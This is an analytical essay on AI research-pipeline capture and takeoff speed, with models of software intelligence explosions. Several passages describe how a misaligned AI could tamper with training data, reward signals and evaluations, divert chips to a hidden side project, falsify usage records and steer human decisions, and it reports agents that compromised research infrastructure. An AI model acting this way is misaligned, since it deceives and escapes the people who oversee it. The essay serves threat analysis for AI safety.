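# How takeoff speed affects the power gained by capturing an AI research pipeline

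## What is a captured AI research pipeline, and what can be done with it?

An AI research pipeline is the people, AI agents, code, data and chips that a company uses to develop its next models. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, writing and running code with little or no human help. OpenAI and Anthropic both use large numbers of agents in their own research. A model is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. If a misaligned model came to set the direction of the pipeline it worked in, it would have considerable power over that company's research, and perhaps over every model the company built afterward.

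Whether it would hold power over anything else is less clear. One company is a small part of the world and depends on others for electricity, money and legal permissions. The answer depends largely on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing people in most fields. If that takes a few months, controlling a single pipeline for that time might be enough to overpower everyone else. If it takes ten years, rivals, auditors and governments have most of a decade to discover the capture and respond.

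### From an idea to a working model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a finer division by the research institute Epoch AI, with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

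Suppose a researcher suspects that a different way of filtering the training text would make the next model better at mathematics. Somebody has to decide to give the idea some chips. Somebody then writes the filter, trains a few small models with it and a few without, and compares them. Most ideas fail at this point. If this one works, the team tries it at a larger scale and then merges it into the core training run, which uses a large share of the company's chips. Evaluators test the finished model's abilities and check it for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Senior staff decide whether to use it inside the company, sell it or hold it back. If they use it inside the company, it joins the agents that are building the next model.

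OpenAI's researchers point out that capabilities advance only when all these steps go right together, and that a failure at any one can hold up the rest. A misaligned agent would therefore not need to control every step to affect the whole project. It could do so by filtering the data, supplying the reward signal (the score that rates a model's outputs during training) or summarising the test results.

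The public sees little of this. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, they use the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the world's most advanced systems to be deployed internally first.

### Two ways to capture a pipeline

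An AI research pipeline is captured when a misaligned AI sets its direction, whether or not the company knows. A misaligned agent that writes bad code in one part of the project has not captured the pipeline, because it doesn't set the direction of the whole. Nor has a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them elsewhere, because the pipeline stays with the company.

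Capture does not require a break-in either. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares a misaligned model to a human insider, whose authorised access and special understanding of an organisation let them do damage that an outsider could not. The paper focuses on government agencies, but the comparison fits an AI company at least as well. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem, and in about two hours Claude had traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. A misaligned model in Claude's position would have had the same access and could have misused it.

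Capture does not require formal authority either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a later Apollo report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), cites a trial in which AI agents advised human participants while covertly assigned to favour one option. The participants chose that option 86% of the time. The trial was quite different from a meeting about whether to release a model, where several people with different interests argue over the evidence, but it illustrates how a person can keep the right to decide while losing most of their influence over the decision.

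There are two forms of capture, and they differ in who gets the benefit of the research.

In **steering the main project**, the AI distorts the company's official research. Pistillo and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent with a say in decisions could push research towards the model designs that people will find hardest to monitor, or approve safety experiments that use up resources and teach nobody anything. Lower down the pipeline, an agent could tamper with training data or reward signals so that successor models share its goals, and tamper with evaluations so that the company thinks the successors are safe. The AI therefore gains influence over the next models, over how the chips are used and over what people learn about either. It also gains the use of the company's full resources, including staff who believe they are simply doing their jobs.

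The drawback for the AI is that the company gains too, because any better model from the main project goes to customers, the security team and whoever is writing the monitoring software. The AI can also distort the project only so much, because the company will look for the cause if its models start to fall behind its rivals'.

In a **hidden side project**, the AI diverts some of the company's chips to its own work. Stix and colleagues describe a scheming system, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, gathering access and resources through its job in the pipeline. Pistillo and colleagues mention that such an agent could spend compute on improving its hacking abilities, so that it can better get around the company's safeguards. The AI keeps what it learns from the project, and it tells people nothing, true or false, unless it falsifies the usage records to hide the work.

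A side project is limited by its scale. With 2% of the chips, it can run roughly 2% of the experiments, and a much larger share would be hard to explain in a company where research teams compete for every chip. But its share of the chips probably understates the danger, because an insider can read what the main project discovers. The side project therefore starts from the company's best methods and needs only to add a private difference, such as a specialised skill or an unmonitored copy of the model. It is much more plausible as a way to gain a specific dangerous advantage than to overtake the main project in general ability. The two forms can also support each other, since an AI with influence over official decisions could approve its own side project's compute requests without scrutiny.

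Under either form, people keep the power supply, the budget and the right to stop the work. OpenAI has used that right. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the software service its training depended on, then restored it with significant new restrictions. In August it restricted its Astra model further, and within a week the number of chips running experiments with Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%.

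OpenAI reports that researchers then moved to other models, and that the increase there offset about 85% of the Astra decline. A company can evidently halt a line of research quickly, but the chips then go to other work, and an AI with influence over that work would keep some of the power it had. The people with the right to stop research also rely on test results and summaries to decide whether to do so. If the AI shapes these, it has some influence over whether anybody sees a reason to stop.

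### Why one company might be enough

At first, the captor's power extends roughly as far as the company's computer systems. In most industries it would stay that limited. An AI that secretly directed a car maker's design office could influence a great many cars, but it is hard to see how that would let it rule anyone. Its leverage, meaning how much power over the wider world a given amount of control over one pipeline yields, would be low.

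AI development looks different because better AI helps to make better AI, so progress can feed on itself. Stix and colleagues expect automated research to create a "winner takes all" dynamic because AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in the company, and whoever automates them first is best placed to get further ahead. AI's skills are also general. Anthropic expects the skills of systems that can do AI research on their own to carry over to the rest of science, and some would presumably carry over to hacking, weapons design and persuasion too.

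Effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, is a useful measure for tracking the feedback. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same ability with half the computation, the company's effective compute doubles without any new chips. A captor would naturally work on software efficiency, because the pipeline they already direct produces better software, while new chips require factories, contracts, electricity and the approval of many people outside the company.

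The most extreme outcome of capturing a pipeline would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition and dominate the world. Better software alone would not be enough to achieve this. Anthropic, which takes self-improving AI very seriously, cautions that achieving it would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves. Even a more intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. Control of one pipeline could therefore become control of the world only if research sped up a great deal and the resulting ability turned into power before the slower parts of the world became an obstacle. Someone could accept the first condition and still doubt the second.

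*RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea of recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors) to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and so rapidly surpass human intelligence, which he called an intelligence explosion. He did not settle how long the explosion would last, and most of the later debate has been about that.

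In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three speeds at which machine intelligence could go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In his scheme, the speed is the effort that goes into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system itself supplies most of that effort, the effort grows as the system becomes more capable, and the takeoff can become very fast unless further improvements get harder at a similar rate.

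Bostrom then argued that the leading project's power depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of the next project. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before anybody else begins, and may well have a decisive advantage. If it lasts twenty years, several projects go through it at the same time.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the prediction of a fast takeoff in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because, before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, and that one will already have changed the world a great deal. Economic growth in a slow takeoff would still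 be faster than any in history, and Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff implies larger effects from AI sooner.

Takeoff speed affects how strong an opposition the captor of a pipeline faces. In Bostrom's fast case, the captor's opponents have hardly any comparable AI to help them, while in Christiano's case they are rivals, companies and governments whose AI is nearly as good as the captor's. However, Bostrom measured a system's ability and Christiano measured economic output. A model could gain a great deal of ability inside one company before any of it showed up in growth statistics. Christiano's argument is least reassuring in that situation, so it matters how much capability companies hold back for their own use.

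### Two clocks

The response time is the time from the start of the capture until people have both noticed it and acted effectively against it. The capture gives the captor power on a global scale only if they build up a decisive advantage within that time.

A toy calculation shows how takeoff speed affects whether a capture succeeds. Let *m* be the captured pipeline's progress multiplier, meaning that its AI improves *m* times as fast as it did at some earlier, ordinary pace. Suppose for now that everyone else continues at the ordinary pace, and that the captor starts level with its rivals and needs a lead worth *L* years of ordinary progress. The captor gains *m* − 1 years of lead per calendar year, so it needs *L*/(*m* − 1) years. If *L* is 3, this takes three years with a multiplier of 2 and four months with a multiplier of 10. If the response time is one year, the capture succeeds only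 with the multiplier of 10.

A fast takeoff helps the captor mainly when its rivals don't speed up too. If the captured pipeline runs at 10 times the ordinary pace and its rivals run at 8 times, its lead grows by two years of ordinary progress each year, and the captor needs eighteen months to get far enough ahead. In this example the response arrives in time, even though AI progress is extraordinarily fast everywhere.

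The numbers are made up, and the real quantities are less simple. Nobody knows how large *L* is, or whether a given lead in AI research always yields the same amount of power. The multiplier would also change over time. Faster research gives people less time to check each piece of work, so more research gets done before they respond, although better AI might help the people who are looking for trouble. The response time also depends on the form of capture. A hidden side project uses chips that somebody could notice are missing. If someone steers the main project instead, every chip is officially doing what the company asked, so people would have to notice something odd about the research itself.

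It would help to know in advance which kind of takeoff is coming. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the path of automated AI research. It also warns that extreme intelligence explosions may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand.

### How much of the work AI agents do

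An AI can capture only the parts of the pipeline it has access to, so it matters how much companies have already handed to agents. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover into carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. The handover is much further along in some of these than in others.

The automation of execution in AI research is far along. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and by November the share was above 90%, according to a company statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. The amount of code is among the least informative measures, as Anthropic itself concedes about lines of code. Success rates on research tasks are more informative. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to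 four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows that success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run and at 25% of those to write software for running and serving models. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not all be due to improvement in the agents.

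In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours, spread over many agents at once, for each eight hours of human work. The figure has circulated in a form that deserves some suspicion. It measures activity, so six hours that an agent spends on a hopeless approach count as much as six hours spent on a good one.

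In November, OpenAI published a sequel to *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which raised the figure for agent-workdays from the summer's 3.1 to 5.7. Accounts of the unit differ. Pistillo and colleagues give it in one place as 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday and in another as 5.7 per researcher per day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la ...* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the May level. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday. The rise since the summer is therefore either steeper than the two figures suggest or impossible to infer from them.

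Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic rates AI's role in the work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct course and approve the result. In the passages that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic says Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, "AI collaborates", where agents do large chunks under close human direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

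Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and decisions to deploy. The definition doesn't support this inference, because somebody still sets and approves the tasks that agents lead. Elsewhere in the same report, they write that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handover. They also point out that a company-wide average can hide a line of research in which agents lead every task, which matters because a captor would need only one such line to begin with.

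Human review has declined quickly too, and people now look at only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which creates a strong incentive to remove the remaining human steps.

According to OpenAI's September report, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind recent models had come from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra,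 released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. But these moments were picked because the human had chosen badly, and on 127 others where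 the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving on this test, but it does not show that they have better research judgement than the people they work with.

In another Anthropic project, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. This is a fair picture of the division of labour in 2026, when agents can already run a whole investigation into a question that somebody else has posed.

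All these figures come from the companies, and in several cases a model did the grading. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic used Claude. No human team could read that many sessions, but this means people already rely on the systems that work in the pipeline for part of what they know about it. Outside checks are rare. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the most extensive one in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It came with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder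 Sam McCandlish, who summarized METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

For now, human control over the large decisions rests mostly on company practice rather than commitment. Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions the companies commit to leaving to humans no matter how capable the agents become. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but it has not yet said which ones.

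There is no known case of a captured AI research pipeline. Agents at several companies acted outside their permitted bounds during 2026, but no public evidence suggests that any of them set the direction of a company's research. The closest warning about capture came in May 2026, when METR judged that companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, which are the smallest kind of hidden side project.

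## When does automated AI research keep speeding up?

Through 2026, people still chose the problems and judged the results in most of the research that AI agents did. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research without people. Research might then jump to a higher speed, because a company would suddenly have far more research labour than it could ever hire. It might also keep getting faster after the jump, because each improvement in the AI would make it a better researcher. People often call both of these an intelligence explosion, but a company could get the jump without any further acceleration. The prospects of someone who captured its research pipeline would then be very different.

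Most work on this question holds the supply of chips fixed, to separate the effect of better research from that of buying more hardware. If progress still accelerates, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. "Software" means everything other than more computing power that makes AI better, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools that let a model act as an agent.

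### The feedback loop

Say a company's agents find a way to run the same model with half the computation. The company can now run twice as many agents on the chips it already has. These agents do more research and find the next improvement, which frees up chips for still more agents. An improvement can also make each agent more capable. Such an improvement counts as a doubling of software if it raises the agents' total intellectual output as much as running twice as many of them would.

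Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to weigh this against the feedback loop. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

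Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and the times keep shrinking so quickly that all the doublings together take only eight months. Taken literally, the toy model reaches infinite efficiency at that point, so in reality something outside the model would have to stop the speedup.

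At the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Every doubling then takes two months, so progress is exponential.

### What *r* measures

The returns to software R&D (*r*) are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.63 if each doubling of software takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as many. Ideas get harder to find, which lowers *r*. Researchers working at the same time also lower it by partly duplicating each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress.

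Economists describe both effects with an equation, or law of motion, that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Davidson and Houlden, adapts it to a company that has fully automated its research:

$$\dot S = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = dS$$

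*S* is the level of software, and the dotted *S* is how fast it is rising. *R* is the research input, which combines research labour *L* and experimental compute *C*. The exponent λ captures duplication (λ = 1 means there is none), β captures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. The other letters are constants that fix the units. The last equation creates a feedback loop by making research labour grow in proportion to the quality of the software.

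If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to *S* raised to the power λα − β. Better software therefore speeds up progress if λα is larger than β, and slows it down if λα is smaller. The model uses two combinations of these exponents. One is *p* = λα, the number of times the pace of research doubles if the amount of parallel labour doubles. The other is *r* = λα/β, which is the returns to software R&D adjusted for the fixed supply of chips. With these, each doubling time follows from the one before:

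$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time} \times 2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

At *r* = 1 the exponent is zero, so every doubling takes as long as the last. When *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. When *r* is below 1, they get longer. *p* does not affect this threshold, but a low *p* makes both an explosion and a fizzle more gradual.

### Three values of *r*, worked by hand

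Forethought assumes that software was recently doubling every three months and that full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, in the median case. The first doubling after automation therefore takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The paper's median for *p* is 0.3.

With *r* at 0.7, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/0.7 − 1), or about 0.13, so each doubling takes about 9% longer than the last. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and with *r* at 2, about 10% less.

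If *r* never changed, software would become infinitely good after 11 months at *r* = 1.2 and after less than 4 months at *r* = 2. The model avoids this by including a ceiling, the best software that could ever run on the hardware. The model lowers *r* by the same amount with every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. The median distance to the ceiling is 11 years of progress at recent rates. The results below convert this to 44 doublings, using the rate of four a year given in a note in the paper.

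| Starting *r* | Software doublings after 4 months | Software doublings after 12 months | First year's gain, in years of software progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 11.9 | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 10.2 |

At the pace before automation, software would have doubled four times in the year. So even with *r* at 0.7, where progress slows from the first month, the company gets more than three years of software progress in the first year. If *r* stayed at 0.7 instead of falling towards the ceiling, it would get 3.9 years. In the model, half of recent AI progress comes from software and half from additional compute, so these years of software progress amount to between 1.7 and 1.9 years of AI progress overall.

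When *r* starts at 1.2, it is above the threshold, so progress accelerates, but only for eight doublings. The time per doubling falls from about 11 days to just under 10, and then lengthens again because *r* has dropped below 1. If the company had kept its initial eightfold speed for the whole year, software would have doubled 32 times, more than the 26 in the table. So in the median case, nearly all of the first year's progress comes from the initial jump in speed.

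When *r* is 2, progress accelerates so much that software is doubling in less than three days just before the end of the fourth month. By the end of the year, software is close to the ceiling, and another doubling takes over three months.

Eth and Davidson also work through an example with *r* at 0.7. They start with a doubling time of one month and leave out duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting *p* to 1. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. That is five doublings, compared with 13 in the example above. Both examples use the same *r*, so the difference comes entirely from the other assumptions. Depending on those assumptions, a company's progress over a year can be unremarkable or very dramatic, even in a fizzle.

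### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so the estimates are based on research done by humans. If the efficiency of a field's software has doubled more times than the field's research effort, its *r* is probably above 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits Jones's law to several kinds of software. For four of them, it uses a published estimate of how fast efficiency improved and a count of the people who wrote papers on the subject, taken from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

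| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but in three of the fields the range extends well below it. The ranges are wide because each estimate uses a single data point for efficiency, the average improvement over the whole period. One data point is not enough to test whether the law fits the field, and the estimates depend partly on prior assumptions. Some of the data points are also rough. For example, the two-year figure for satisfiability solvers combines a remark in another paper's abstract, that algorithms had contributed at least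 as much as hardware, with the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency.

Erdil and colleagues had much better data for computer chess. Volunteers test proposed changes to the Stockfish engine on a public platform, which provided a daily record of research effort and 255 measurements of progress. The estimate of *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below the threshold of 1 but not by enough to rule out a value of 1. Simply dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. It is a little worrying that the field with the best data has the lowest *r*, and that the simplest method was so far off there.

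Counting researchers may also be the wrong way to measure effort. When Erdil and colleagues applied the same methods to productivity in the whole US economy, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. For software, they note that growth in computing power for experiments might also have contributed to progress. If so, an estimate based only on author counts overstates how much researchers contributed, and a company that added researchers without adding chips would make less progress than the estimate implies.

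This last problem matters a lot for the feedback loop, which runs on a fixed supply of chips. Forethought gives labour and compute equal weight, so α is 0.5. Multiplying the computer-vision median by 0.5 gives about 0.7, which means progress would slow down.

There is also a reason to revise *r* upwards: the published measurements only cover efficiency, but AI researchers would become smarter as well as cheaper. After adjusting for both the chips and the AI's growing intelligence, Forethought arrives at 1.7. It then subtracts 0.5 because companies will have used up some of the easier improvements before they reach full automation, which gives its median of 1.2. The allowance for smarter AI must raise the estimate a lot, and it is the hardest part to measure. Comparing a gain in ability with a gain in efficiency requires deciding how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

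The computer-vision estimate also doesn't quite match the loop, because it concerns how efficiently people can train a model, while the number of agents a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. Training efficiency can double up to twice as often as running efficiency. Forethought therefore made a separate estimate that excludes gains in ability. It lowered the computer-vision figure to about 1 to allow for the mismatch, then raised it to between 1 and 2 because there are other ways to make a finished model run more efficiently, such as training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Eth and Davidson add that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch suggested an *r* for language models at least as high as the one for computer vision.

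The evidence is compatible with values on either side of the threshold of 1. Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of its median, and spreads probability evenly over that range on a log scale. The paper's estimate of about 60% that progress will accelerate after the jump is just the share of that distribution above 1.

### How big the jump might be

The size of the jump depends on what counts as full automation. Forethought defines it as AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much research labour. No company has ever had anything close to this, so estimates of its effect depend on how well people can imagine it.

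Five AI researchers in an earlier survey expected such systems to speed up AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5. If only software speeds up and software accounts for half of progress, that mean corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. The researchers also estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. Those answers implied a mean of 14, or 28 for software. Asking the question differently nearly tripled the estimate, so the survey can't establish much more than the rough scale of the speed-up.

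In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the usual amount of compute but fewer researchers, who also have much less time to think. They argue that someone who expects this company to fall far behind should also expect a company with many automated researchers to move far ahead. This is a good response to anyone who thinks that research labour hardly matters. But a company could suffer badly from losing most of its researchers and still gain fairly little from having 900 times as many, if something else had become the bottleneck by then.

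Forethought estimates an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Its law of motion gives a similar figure if all the extra labour counts as parallel labour, since 900 to the power of 0.3 is about 7.7. That calculation doesn't include β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The size of the initial jump depends on how well additional labour turns into research, but research keeps speeding up afterward only if the gains outrun the growing difficulty. Evidence that automated researchers would give a company a large boost is therefore not evidence that *r* is above 1.

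The jump would probably also be less sudden than it looks in the model. AI systems will become better and cheaper researchers over some period, and full automation at 900 times the labour is only one point along the way. In a variant where the boost builds up over five years, the chance of getting more than ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%, from about 18% in the main version. The chance is higher because the variant begins at an earlier stage, when more improvements are left to find, and so uses a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling, not because a gradual start is itself faster.

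### The ceiling and the forecast

The ceiling is the most speculative part of the model. Forethought estimates it by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in thirty years of learning. If training the first fully automated AI researchers takes 10²⁸ operations, AI is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than a person. Forethought widens this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

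AI could also learn more efficiently than people do. People see far less data than would be ideal for a brain of their size, and spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research. Evolution also had to build the brain out of slow cells with mostly local connections. Forethought guesses how much AI could gain from improving on each of these and several other limits, such as 3 to 300 times from better data and 3 to 10 times from better coordination. Multiplied together, the gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10, partly because it may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and people brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

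Nothing in the historical record comes close to this. The largest gain in training efficiency that the paper cites is two orders of magnitude in three years. Some readers, however, thought the range was too narrow. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors agreed that the real uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allows, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range widened in both directions, early fizzles would presumably become more likely too.

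Forethought then ran the model many times, each time with values drawn at random from the ranges.

| Overall AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| More than 10 years | 18% | 12% |

In the paper's model, the progress multiplier averaged over one year has about a 60% chance of exceeding 3 and about a 20% chance of exceeding 10. A multiplier of 3 would fit three years of progress into one, and three years was roughly the time from GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, to the first ChatGPT. A multiplier of 30 would need either a ceiling 30 orders of magnitude away or a radically new approach to AI.

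The ten-year result doesn't fit the conversion in the paper's note. Ten years of overall progress would take 80 software doublings, but at four doublings per year of distance, even the most distant ceiling is only 64 doublings away. The simulation must therefore allow more doublings before the ceiling than the note implies. If each year of distance were worth eight doublings instead of four, the median ceiling would be 88 doublings away, and the company in the worked example with *r* at 1.2 would get about 35 doublings in its first year instead of 26. A steady eightfold speed would give it 32, so acceleration still contributes little in the median case.

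The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The model extrapolates trends without describing how AI would find the improvements. It assumes that returns fall smoothly as software approaches the ceiling, but they might collapse early or hold up until near the end. In the model, the company never pauses to understand a result, test an AI model for safety or consult its lawyers. It also gets no new chips, which makes the forecast too low if companies keep buying them. The time needed to train each new AI model matters less than one might expect, since letting the company spend some of its software gains on shorter training runs hardly changed the probabilities.

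A more consequential assumption is that labour can partly make up for a lack of experimental compute. Ege Erdil, lead author on the estimates of *r*, is sceptical about an explosion. Forethought reports that in 2025 he and Matthew Barnett doubted one would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or a little over three doublings. At eleven days each, these would take less than six weeks. Others expect much more. The model gives a probability of about 20% to an explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues.

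### What a captor would gain

If a captor steers the main project, its rivals never automate their research, and everyone adds chips at the same rate, the captor's lead in the worked example peaks at about 1.2 years of overall AI progress with *r* at 0.7, 2.9 years with *r* at 1.2, and 4.6 years with *r* at 2. If the captor needs a three-year lead, as in the earlier toy calculation, it gets one in a little over four months when *r* is 2 but never gets one when *r* is 0.7. When *r* is 1.2, it falls just short if the ceiling is 44 doublings away and succeeds within the year if the ceiling is 88 away.

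Rivals would probably automate too, however, and *r* then affects how the captor's lead changes. Suppose a rival reaches full automation three months after the captured company and follows the same path. With *r* at 0.7, the captor is six doublings ahead on the day the rival starts. The lead falls to four doublings two months later, and by the end of the captor's first year it is below two. The captor has its best chance at the start, while the captured company is the only one that is fully automated. Once the rival automates too, it improves faster than the captor.

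With *r* at 2, the captor is about 14 doublings ahead when the rival starts, and about 26 ahead two months later. Both companies go through the same process, but growth compounds, so the captor's three-month head start is worth more and more. Then the captor approaches the ceiling, and the rival closes most of the gap. By the end of the captor's first year, its lead is about one doubling, even smaller than in the fizzle. The captor would need to use its few months of enormous lead to do something with a lasting effect, such as preventing the rival from continuing.

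In the median case, where *r* is 1.2, the captor stays about nine doublings ahead for the first two months of the rival's automation, but its lead falls to about three doublings by the end of the year. A rival three months behind would therefore limit what the captor could do, unless *r* were well above the threshold.

A hidden side project would get much less from the feedback loop. With 2% of the chips, as in the earlier example, and the model's value of 0.6 for λ, its research would run at about a tenth of the main project's speed, rather than a fiftieth, because a smaller effort wastes less on duplicated work. Even after an eightfold jump, the side project would be slower than the company's human researchers were before automation. Whatever the value of *r*, it would need about three and a half years to make, by itself, the progress that the main project makes in four months.

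## Does a fixed supply of chips cap the speed-up?

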